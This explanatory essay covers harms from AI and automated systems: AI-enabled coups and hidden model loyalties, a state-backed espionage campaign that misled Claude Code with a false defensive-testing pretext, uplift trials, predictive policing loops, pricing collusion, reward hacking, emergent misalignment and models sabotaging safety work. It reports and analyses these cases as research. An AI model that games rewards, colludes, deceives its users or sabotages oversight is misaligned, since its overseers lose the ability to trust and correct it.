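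The official reason for the disclosure was a threat against President Roosevelt that a man had allegedly made on a train 17 months earlier. The man had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia. Seltzer thought the quick reply suggested a well-established process for such requests, but the files contain no similar request about Japanese Americans elsewhere, and it is unclear whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the disclosure was legal under the wartime provision, which expired in 1947.

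The census did not cause the internment, and the government could have pursued it without the bureau's help. Seltzer and Anderson accept that an abuse may go ahead even if officials withhold data, but argue that the perpetrators are then likely to work less efficiently, which may save lives. Shortly after the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the register, a safeguard that works even if later officials are unwilling to withhold data.

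### Fewer people to persuade

Austin could delay the release of census returns because the intelligence agencies needed his bureau. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this kind of obstacle to a much larger crime, seizing control of a state. Even dictators have relied on soldiers to obey orders and officials to run the country, and any of these people may refuse, leak the plan or desert. If AI systems could do their work, the few people who controlled the systems would need much less cooperation.

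A plot that needs fewer helpers is less likely to be stopped by a refusal. Suppose each helper has a 5% chance of refusing, they decide independently, and a single refusal is enough to expose the plot. If it needs 100 people, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With five people it is about 77%. Real conspirators do not decide independently, and one refusal may not stop them, as Austin's replacement by Capt suggests, but a smaller group still has an advantage.

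Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described several routes to such control. A head of state could equip the army with AI systems that obey him personally, regardless of the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government and the army later adopt. A small group might also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, develop weapons and break into computers while its rivals have nothing comparable. All of these people are insiders who already have access. AI gives them the capability and lets them act without relying on people who might have refused to help.

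The argument concerns future systems, since a regime can't do without its soldiers and officials until AI can replace most of them. Those soldiers and officials might also notice what was happening and resist while they still could. The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems, with few people left to check them. If a system pursued its own goals, it might take the power the plotters had gathered, in which case misuse would have led to agent-driven harm.

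### Attackers who delegate the work

An outside attacker starts without access, and a shortage of skilled people has traditionally limited how many targets he can attack at once. AI agents can ease that shortage. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had told the model it was taking part in defensive security tests.

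Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The AI also supplied much of the capability. People supplied the motive, chose the targets, and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

That percentage is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to its own service, and did not explain how it weighed human decisions against automated steps. For one stage of an attack, the company compared one to four hours of work by the agent with two to ten minutes by a person. The person's share of the time was small, but the attack would have stopped without his approval.

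Outside security researchers objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account, and some suspected the account was marketing. Anthropic also corrected its public summary a day after publication. It had first written that the agent made thousands of requests per second at its peak, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

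The company reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The company also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. But it described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the case is weak evidence about what beginners can do.

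*Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say* (Satter, Reuters, November 2026) describes a later case, the theft of more than 2,000 documents related to Tajikistan's national security. CloudSEK, a cybersecurity company in Singapore, found that the hackers had accidentally left their server open to the internet. The server held their instructions to an AI agent, which they ran with Hermes, an open-source framework. CloudSEK said that the hackers told the agent what to do and that the agent planned the attacks, carried them out, kept notes and wrote reports. The reconnaissance began around mid-August, and the hackers got into the government's electronic document system about two weeks later.

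The instructions show that people intended this break-in, unlike those of July 2026, in which AI agents entered other organisations' computers without being asked to. The people's identity is less certain. CloudSEK identified them as Silent Lynx, a group that other researchers have linked to Kazakhstan. It found evidence that they spoke Russian, kept Kazakh business hours and often used a residential Kazakh internet connection. A careful impostor could fake some of these signs, and neither government immediately answered Reuters' questions.

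The two cases also differ in how a defender could respond. Anthropic could close the accounts GTG-1002 was using. Nobody can take an open-source framework away from its users, although a company may still be able to cut off the model it uses.

### How much the system adds

The share of work that an agent does is a poor measure of how much it helps. Both groups might have broken into the same computers without AI if they had used more people and taken more time. Analysts therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much a system raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, compared with what she could do without it. If *p*₁ is the success rate of people who have the system and *p*₀ is the rate of similar people who do not, then

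uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

An agent that does 90% of the work for a group that would have succeeded anyway provides no uplift. But an uplift of one percentage point means ten more successes if a thousand people try.

Espionage cases provide no estimate of *p*₀, because nobody sees how the same attackers would have done without AI. A randomised trial does, because chance alone decides who gets the system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The other 76 had only the internet. The models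 ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help without those safeguards.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. The estimated uplift is therefore −1.4 percentage points. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal.

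| | Internet only | With language models | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, rates assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 |
| Core tasks, rates that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 |
| Core tasks, result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| Growing cells in culture, result | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 |

The result is evidence against the large effect that the forecasters predicted, but it provides little evidence about smaller ones. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift is roughly −9 to +6 percentage points. Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79 between the two success rates, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to more than doubling it. The researchers calculated that, with so few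 successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

Some other results suggest that models helped modestly. People with models did better at growing cells in culture, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

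Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and those who had models thought less of them over time. On the task that needed exact genetic sequences, the models often produced wrong ones, and a novice may not know enough to spot the error.

These weaknesses are specific to particular models and users, and both have changed since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems specialised in biology that make fewer errors of this kind, and they expect novices to get better at getting useful information from models. Software that guides the user or automates laboratory work could also help. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do.

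Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and practised the steps separately rather than as one project. A high success rate would therefore not have shown that a novice could make a weapon at home.

Repeating the trial with current models would test whether uplift has grown. If the success rate without AI stayed at 6.6%, researchers would need roughly 320 participants in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

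## How harm arises that nobody intended

Nobody wanted the woman in the surname case to lose her income, so a motive to harm cannot explain her loss. The explanation has to start elsewhere, perhaps with how the system's parts connect, what data it collects or what target it is set to optimize. Researchers have worked out several explanations of this kind in detail, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. In all of them, people's choices lead to harm that nobody intended.

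### Small faults in a fast system

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of harm from interaction in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and concluded that such accidents are normal for some systems. He called them normal because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent. Better parts and more careful operators can therefore make them rarer but cannot rule them out.

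The accident started when routine maintenance interrupted the water supply to the plant's steam generators. Backup pumps started at once, but workers had left valves on the pumps' pipes closed after earlier maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose until a relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the control system was sending power to the valve, so when it went out, the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A reading from another instrument led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

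Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. Its interactions were complex, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways the designers had not planned and the operators could not easily see. It was also tightly coupled, meaning that its steps followed one another with too little slack for the operators to pause the process while they worked out what was happening. Complexity produces unexpected combinations of faults, and tight coupling lets them spread. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so a timetabling error there rarely causes serious harm.

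The surname case has both properties on a small scale, although none of its parts failed. If the payments program waited a month before stopping anyone's money, the benefits office would usually update its record in time, and the mismatch would still occur but do no harm. Trading algorithms, like those in the 2010 flash crash, leave people much less time to intervene.

Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, are hard to measure, and it is easy to attribute them to a system after it has failed. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other Berkeley researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which look dangerous by Perrow's standards, and found organisations that had run them for long periods with few serious accidents. They attributed much of this record to training and to backup staff and equipment. Perrow thought backups also add parts, which can interact in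 new ways. Three Mile Island partly supports his view, since the valve that stuck open was a safety device.

Perrow did not regard these accidents as fate, since people decide how much slack to leave in a system and whether to build it at all. He recommended abandoning nuclear power because he thought no way of organising it would make it safe enough. In the benefits office, someone decided that the payments program would stop payments without a waiting period. That person may never have heard of the monthly surname update, but the decision was still a choice about how much harm an error elsewhere would do.

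### Patrols that generate their own evidence

Predictive policing programs use records of past crime to decide where to send police. Some of those records depend on where the police have been, because officers can discover crime only in places they visit. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) showed mathematically how this dependence can distort a forecast even if every officer is honest and every record is accurate.

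Their model has one police officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds *a* balls for district A and *b* balls for district B, which stand for the crimes on record. Each morning the program draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. The officer finds a crime with probability *p* in A and *q* in B. The rule for a single day is then:

- The officer goes to A with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), and otherwise to B.
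- If the officer finds a crime in A, *a* rises by one. If the officer finds a crime in B, *b* rises by one.

Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged, so the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is *bq* / (*ap* + *bq*).

Ensign and colleagues give the example of two districts, A with a crime rate of 10% and B with a rate of 11%. They wanted each district to receive police in proportion to its crime, so B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. Suppose the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and the first few crimes discovered happen to be in B.

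| Balls for A and B | B's share of patrols | Chance that the next new record is from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| 10 and 11 | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 10 and 12 | 54.5% | 56.9% |
| 10 and 20 | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| 10 and 90 | 90.0% | 90.8% |

In the second row the patrols match the crime rates exactly, but the process continues. B's share of new records is higher than its share of patrols in every row, because its records reflect both its higher crime rate and the extra visits. Each new record then leads to more visits. A run of discoveries in A can reverse the drift toward B for a while, but the shares can settle only at 0% or 100%. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the patrols with probability 1.

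The shift of patrols toward B can take a very long time. On an average path, B's count grows as the 1.1th power of A's, because 11% is 1.1 times 10%. For B to go from half the patrols to 90%, A's count would have to grow about 3.5 billion times over. That would take longer than any city will last, and until then early luck would matter more than the real difference in crime. The shift is much faster if the program discards old data. If it planned each round of patrols only from the previous round's records, B would have 90% of them after about 24 rounds.

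If the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols each receives is random, with odds that depend on the starting counts. If each district starts with one ball, its share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the program does not reliably settle on an equal split.

The researchers ran the model on data from an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The neighbourhood with the most recorded drug crime had 609 incidents, the next had 379, and one picked at random had 7. Estimates of actual drug use, based on health surveys, were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. By those estimates, the first neighbourhood should get 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second and 61.0% when paired with the random one. But in simulations of 1,000 days in which the urn also lost 1%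 of its balls each round, all the patrols eventually went to the first neighbourhood in both pairings.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can report crimes regardless of where police patrol. When reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula sends about 60% of the two neighbourhoods' patrols to the first, only about three percentage points too many. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

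The correction is to discard some of what the police discover. After each discovery the program draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball belongs to the other district. The chance of adding a ball for A on a given day becomes

*a* / (*a* + *b*) × *p* × *b* / (*a* + *b*),

and the chance for B is the same expression with *q* in place of *p*. The patrol shares cancel, so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. Suppose that both districts have a crime rate of 10% and A gets 900 of 1,000 visits. The police will find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The program keeps a tenth of the first group and nine tenths of the second, which leaves nine from each. It does not filter residents' reports in this way, because they do not depend on patrols.

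In simulations, the same filter worked on PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, without changes to the program, though its forecasts remained noisy. Ensign and colleagues warn that the filter may fail if discovered or reported crime does not track actual crime, and there is considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a field trial in Los Angeles that found no sign of biased arrests. The trial covered three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a human crime analyst drew the map, chosen at random each day, and the officers did not know which. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested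 did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (*P* = 0.70). Inside the target areas, there were roughly twice as many arrests on algorithm days, but the areas the algorithm chose also had more crime.

| Division | Arrests in target areas (analyst → algorithm) | Arrests per recorded crime (analyst → algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 → 61 | 14.9% → 8.5% |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 → 57 | 7.0% → 5.6% |
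| Southwest | 102 → 208 | 10.3% → 10.7% |

The arrest counts inside the target areas are small. In Southwest, arrests of Black people there rose from 71 to 158 while arrests of white people stayed at six, yet across all three divisions the ethnic shares of arrests did not differ significantly (*P* = 0.40). The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it cannot detect a bias they shared. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased in the first place. They also disclose in the published version that two of the three authors co-founded PredPol and are among its directors.

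The trial does not refute the urn model, because the Los Angeles program used different data. It forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, mostly from victims' reports, but the feedback loop is strongest when a program is trained on crimes that patrols discover, such as drug crimes. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a program uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue. So a police department largely determines whether it will have a feedback loop when it chooses which records to put in, though the people making that choice may see it as a technical detail.

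### High prices without an agreement

Competing sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. As more firms let software set their prices, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* whether simple learning programs would learn to collude this way on their own.

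In their basic set-up, two simulated firms sell similar products. In each round both firms' programs choose one of 15 prices, which range from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. The programs use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each one keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms might have charged in the previous round and a column for every price it could charge next. That makes 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updates one cell:

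new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row).

The learning rate α controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ, set to 0.95, controls how much future profit counts. At first the programs choose prices at random, but over time they more often choose the price with the highest estimate. They start with no information about the market, cannot communicate, and have no instructions about cooperation.

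Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A profit gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means that the firms earn as much as if a single owner ran them all. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and experimentation settings, average gains ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting examined most closely, the gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

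High profits alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. The researchers therefore waited until prices had settled and forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within about five to seven rounds. The price cut was unprofitable for the firm that made it in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a cut, most of the gain disappeared. The gain also shrank, to 16%, when they lowered δ to 0.35, which made the programs give much less weight to future profits. The high prices therefore depended on the threat of retaliation, which nobody had programmed.

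Critics doubt that this would happen in real markets, partly because the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open problem. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reviews other researchers' arguments that training would be costly and that competitors could easily exploit such programs. Calvano and colleagues found little room for exploitation once training was complete, but they did not test programs that were still learning. According to *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination* (2024), the design of pricing programs also matters, since those that make heavier use of data in competitive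 settings collude less, and industry profits fall.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition. But the researchers had to infer from price movements which stations used the software, and they could not see how it worked.

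Fish and colleagues replaced Q-learning with large language models, which need no training in the market. They used the same demand equations but ran each simulation for 300 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands. In each round the model chose a new price after receiving its recent prices, sales and profits, its competitor's prices, and its notes from the previous round. The instructions asked it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that the competitor was also a program. OpenAI's GPT-4, the model used in the main experiment, soon charged prices well above the competitive level.

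Small changes in wording had a large effect. One version of the instructions repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. Another included the statement that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions produced high prices, but prices were higher under the first, and profits were close to the monopoly level. A further test added the statement that profit now is better than profit later, which in theory should make collusion harder. Prices barely changed, and the model's notes mentioned price wars more often.

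To test whether those notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choice.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the wording that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The experiments use the same market, so Calvano's measure makes them roughly comparable. The figures for language models here come from the average profits that Fish and colleagues report.

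| Pricing program, two firms | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85% |
| GPT-4, told not to undermine profitability | Close to 100% |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | About 55% |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | About 43% |

The newer model kept prices high, but less effectively than GPT-4 did with the same wording. All of these markets were simulated. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews two further studies suggesting that the problem may extend beyond a pair of similar sellers. In one, language models acting for firms that sold several goods divided the markets between themselves without communicating. In the other, platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of consumers' AI shopping assistants.

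Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who wants only to price fairly. She asks ChatGPT whether using it would lead her to collude, and it says no. She and her honest competitors then all use it and overcharge their customers. Her intent does not explain the high prices, but she chose the goal of long-run profit, and she or her supplier chose the wording of the prompt. If she later reads about these experiments, notices that her margins have doubled and changes nothing, she will be in much the same position as the benefits director who had read the forecast.

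### Scoring well in the wrong way

The police forecasts and the pricing programs caused interaction harm, since no program in either case did anything strange by itself. Agent-driven harm often begins with reward hacking, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier defines as an AI achieving a goal in a way its designers neither wanted nor intended. His *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026) gives several examples from before the era of language models. In a simulated football match, a program learned to kick the ball out of play so that the opposing goalkeeper had to leave the goal empty to throw it in. Another program, meant to evolve a body that could cross a distant finish line, evolved a very tall one that fell over the line. A researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the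 back.

In each case the designer wanted one thing and measured another. The measure works well as long as the program finds only ordinary solutions, since a robot that avoids furniture also sets off fewer sensors. The more widely the program searches, the more likely it is to find a solution that scores well without doing the job. Suppose the ministry's agent takes 30 minutes to read and settle a dispute and one minute to close it unread. In eight hours it can settle 16 disputes or close 480 unread. If its score is the number of disputes closed, closing them unread scores 30 times as high.

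A designer who notices the problem can change the score, for instance by having staff check a sample of closed files. The agent may then find a way to satisfy the checkers without reading the other files. Schneier argues that the problem can never completely disappear, because people always leave things out when they state a goal. Someone who asks a colleague for coffee doesn't need to add that he shouldn't snatch a cup from a stranger, because people usually fill such gaps with shared context and good faith.

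His examples show that reward hacking occurs, but not how often it causes serious harm. Most of them are harmless because the programs could act only within a simulation. An agent with passwords and an internet connection can do more, as the agents that entered other organisations' computers in July 2026 did. People chose both the tools it was given and the score. The ministry could have counted only the disputes in which a claimant received a reasoned answer, though this would have taken longer to check and made the results in its annual report look worse.

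### From one bad habit to many

Reward hacking stays close to the task, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour could change how it behaved on unrelated subjects. They further trained GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try.

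On eight questions the researchers had selected, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some answers recommended dangerous acts, and others said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects their choice of questions. They called the effect emergent misalignment. The version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

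For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy showed almost none of the wider change, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The effect depended on examples in which the assistant appeared to be deceiving the user.

In later work at OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues examined the affected models and found a pattern of internal activity that was also strong when a model processed text about morally questionable characters. Models gave more harmful answers when the researchers strengthened the pattern and fewer when they suppressed it. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely undid the damage. One plausible reading is that a model has already learned many kinds of character from its training text, and that bad examples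 shift it towards an untrustworthy one instead of teaching it a rule about code. This would explain why the change is so broad, but it doesn't predict which bad habits will spread or how far.

Betley's team deliberately trained its models on bad examples, which a company is unlikely to do. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic therefore tested whether reward hacking could have the same effect. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

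That last result shifts much of the responsibility back to people. The developer chooses the tasks, decides whether to check them for easy ways to cheat, and writes the instructions that tell the model how to regard cheating. Before 2025, a developer could reasonably have failed to foresee that a flaw in a programming exercise might affect what a model says about enslaving humans. That failure is harder to excuse now, at least for a developer that trains a model on tasks it knows are easy to cheat on.

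### The same cheat with and without a culprit

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests. Its engineers had written software that used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was being tested. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road. The deception lasted for years, partly because it is hard to tell from outside what software is doing.

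Schneier asks what would happen if engineers instead told an AI to design engine software that gave the best performance and passed the test. The engine performs better with weak pollution controls, and the test requires strong ones only while it is running, so software that strengthens the controls only during the test meets both goals better than software that keeps them strong all the time. A person who designed such software would know that she was cheating. An AI might find the same cheat unless someone had ruled it out, and the engineers might be delighted with the result and never learn how it worked.

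Schneier's example of an AI finding the Volkswagen cheat is hypothetical, and he moves between saying that an AI would do this and saying that it might. The football program and the backwards vacuum cleaner support the weaker claim, because they show that a search can find a loophole its designers missed, but not that it would find this one. A search could find the cheat only if the software received signals that distinguish a test from ordinary driving and nobody penalised it for treating the two differently.

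The company controls both conditions, since it decides which sensors the software can read and whether to measure the car's emissions on the road before selling it. Researchers at West Virginia University made similar measurements in 2014 and found that some Volkswagens emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. They would have found the same gap if an optimiser had written the software. A company that received such measurements and kept selling the cars could no longer blame the cheating on the program alone.

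## How each framing looks for and weighs risks

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen's software came after the cars were on sale, but engineers also search for dangers before a system goes into use. Their method depends on the dangers they expect. An analyst worried about misuse builds a threat model, which describes who might attack or abuse the system, what they want and what they can do. One worried about emergent harm carries out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system can cause harm without an adversary.

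An invented hospital, with invented prices and rates, can illustrate both framings. Its software keeps patients' records and handles drug orders. When a doctor enters an order, the software works out the dose from the patient's recorded weight and checks it against a safe range. A pharmacist then approves the order, and a cabinet on the ward releases the drug to a nurse.

Even the message from the software to the cabinet needs separate protection against accidental damage and deliberate tampering. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain why with a standard example from computer networks. To catch accidental damage, the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again and compares. An intruder who changes the dose can compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against tampering requires a code that also depends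 on a secret key. Testing the checksums on noisy lines would not show the hospital whether the message is safe from an intruder.

### Looking for an adversary

Lin and colleagues describe a security analysis as having three elements: an asset worth protecting, an adversary and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives a procedure for this analysis. The designers list the assets, draw a diagram of how data flows through the system, and mark the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted area to a more trusted one. The hospital's assets include its records, its stock of opioids and its ability to keep prescribing. Its possible adversaries include an extortion gang, a nurse who steals drugs and a clerk who would sell a politician's file.

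The designers then go through the diagram with STRIDE, a list of six threats named for their initials. According to Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created the list in 1999. Microsoft adopted it for teaching after finding that brainstorming worked better with some structure. Microsoft pairs each threat with the property it violates.

| Threat | Property violated | Example in the hospital |
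|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief logs in as a doctor |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes a patient's recorded weight |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A nurse takes opioids under a shared login and denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A clerk sells the politician's file |
| Denial of service | Availability | A gang locks the database and demands money |
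| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A receptionist's account gains the power to approve orders |

Microsoft recommends the list for novices but warns that it may miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker will notice. It tells designers to question their assumptions, including the assumption that everyone with a valid login means well.

One way to think like an attacker is to draw an attack tree. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, put the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. Some branches are alternatives, and the attacker will take the cheapest. Others are steps that the attacker must complete together, so their costs add up. Suppose that an outsider wants the politician's file and has three options:

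- Use a doctor's account for $11,000, by stealing the password ($2,000) and getting hold of the phone that receives the login code ($9,000).
- Bribe a records clerk for $20,000.
- Break into the database from the internet for $60,000.

The cheapest attack costs $11,000. If the hospital replaces the phone codes with physical keys that would cost an attacker $40,000 to obtain, using the account costs $42,000, which is $31,000 more than before. But the outsider can bribe the clerk for $20,000 instead, so the cost of the cheapest attack rises by only $9,000. Schneier gives the example of a safe that an attacker can open by bribing someone who knows the combination. When the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, presumably because the attacker hires thugs to threaten that person instead.

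The prices depend on the adversary. Schneier notes that bored graduate students don't usually resort to bribery or blackmail, while organised criminals may accept the risk of jail. A nurse who is already treating the politician can open the file for nothing. Schneier also admits that the person drawing a tree may forget an attack, and he recommends having other people review the tree, over several months if necessary. Those reviewers would be looking for missing attacks, so they would have no reason to check the scales on the children's ward.

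### Looking for a failure

The children's ward has bought a new scale that sends weights to the software in pounds. The software stores the number without a unit and treats it as kilograms. A 20-kilogram child goes into the record as 44, and a drug prescribed at 10 milligrams per kilogram comes out at 440 milligrams instead of 200.

An engineer might look for such dangers with failure modes and effects analysis. She lists every component, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do. In a common version, she scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. A database server stopping is serious but obvious, so it might score 8 × 3 × 1 = 24. A scale that slowly drifts out of adjustment might score 6 × 4 × 7 = 168, so she would look at it first. The multiplication is rough, since nobody has shown that a severity of 8 is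 twice as bad as a severity of 4. The new scale meets its specification and does not drift, so an engineer who asks only how it might break could easily leave it off her list.

A fault tree, which Critch and Russell used to sort risks, can also estimate how likely a harm is. It has the same shape as an attack tree, but its branches end in failure rates instead of prices. Suppose the software calculates a wrong dose for one order in 1,000, its range check misses one wrong dose in 100, and the pharmacist misses one in 10. If the three are independent, the chance that an order leads to a wrong dose on the ward is

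1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000,000.

The range check and the pharmacist are not independent, because both rely on the recorded weight. Both will pass a dose based on a wrong weight, since 440 milligrams is correct for a 44-kilogram patient. If a tenth of the wrong doses come from a wrong weight, those cases alone amount to one order in 10,000, a hundred times the first estimate. An analyst who knows that both checks use the same weight can add this to the tree, but she has to find it by some means other than the tree.

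### Looking for an unsafe command

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyze harm of this kind. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the method treats an accident as the result of inadequate control rather than of a chain of component failures. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions. They then draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers, each sending commands down and getting feedback from below. In the hospital, the doctor directs the software, which directs the cabinet.

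For every command, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe in each of four ways.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Someone or something gives it when it causes a hazard | The software releases a dose based on a weight in pounds |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The software holds back an urgent second dose because it looks like a duplicate |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The cabinet releases a drug before the patient's allergy record arrives from another ward |
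| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A doctor cancels an infusion, but the cancellation reaches the pharmacy and not the pump |

None of these cases requires a broken part. The analysts next work out why each unsafe command might occur. Every controller relies on a model of what it controls, so they pay particular attention to whether that model is accurate. Here, the software's model of the child has the wrong weight. In the last step, the analysts turn this finding into a requirement that the software must not release a weight-based dose unless the unit is known and the weight is plausible for the patient's age.

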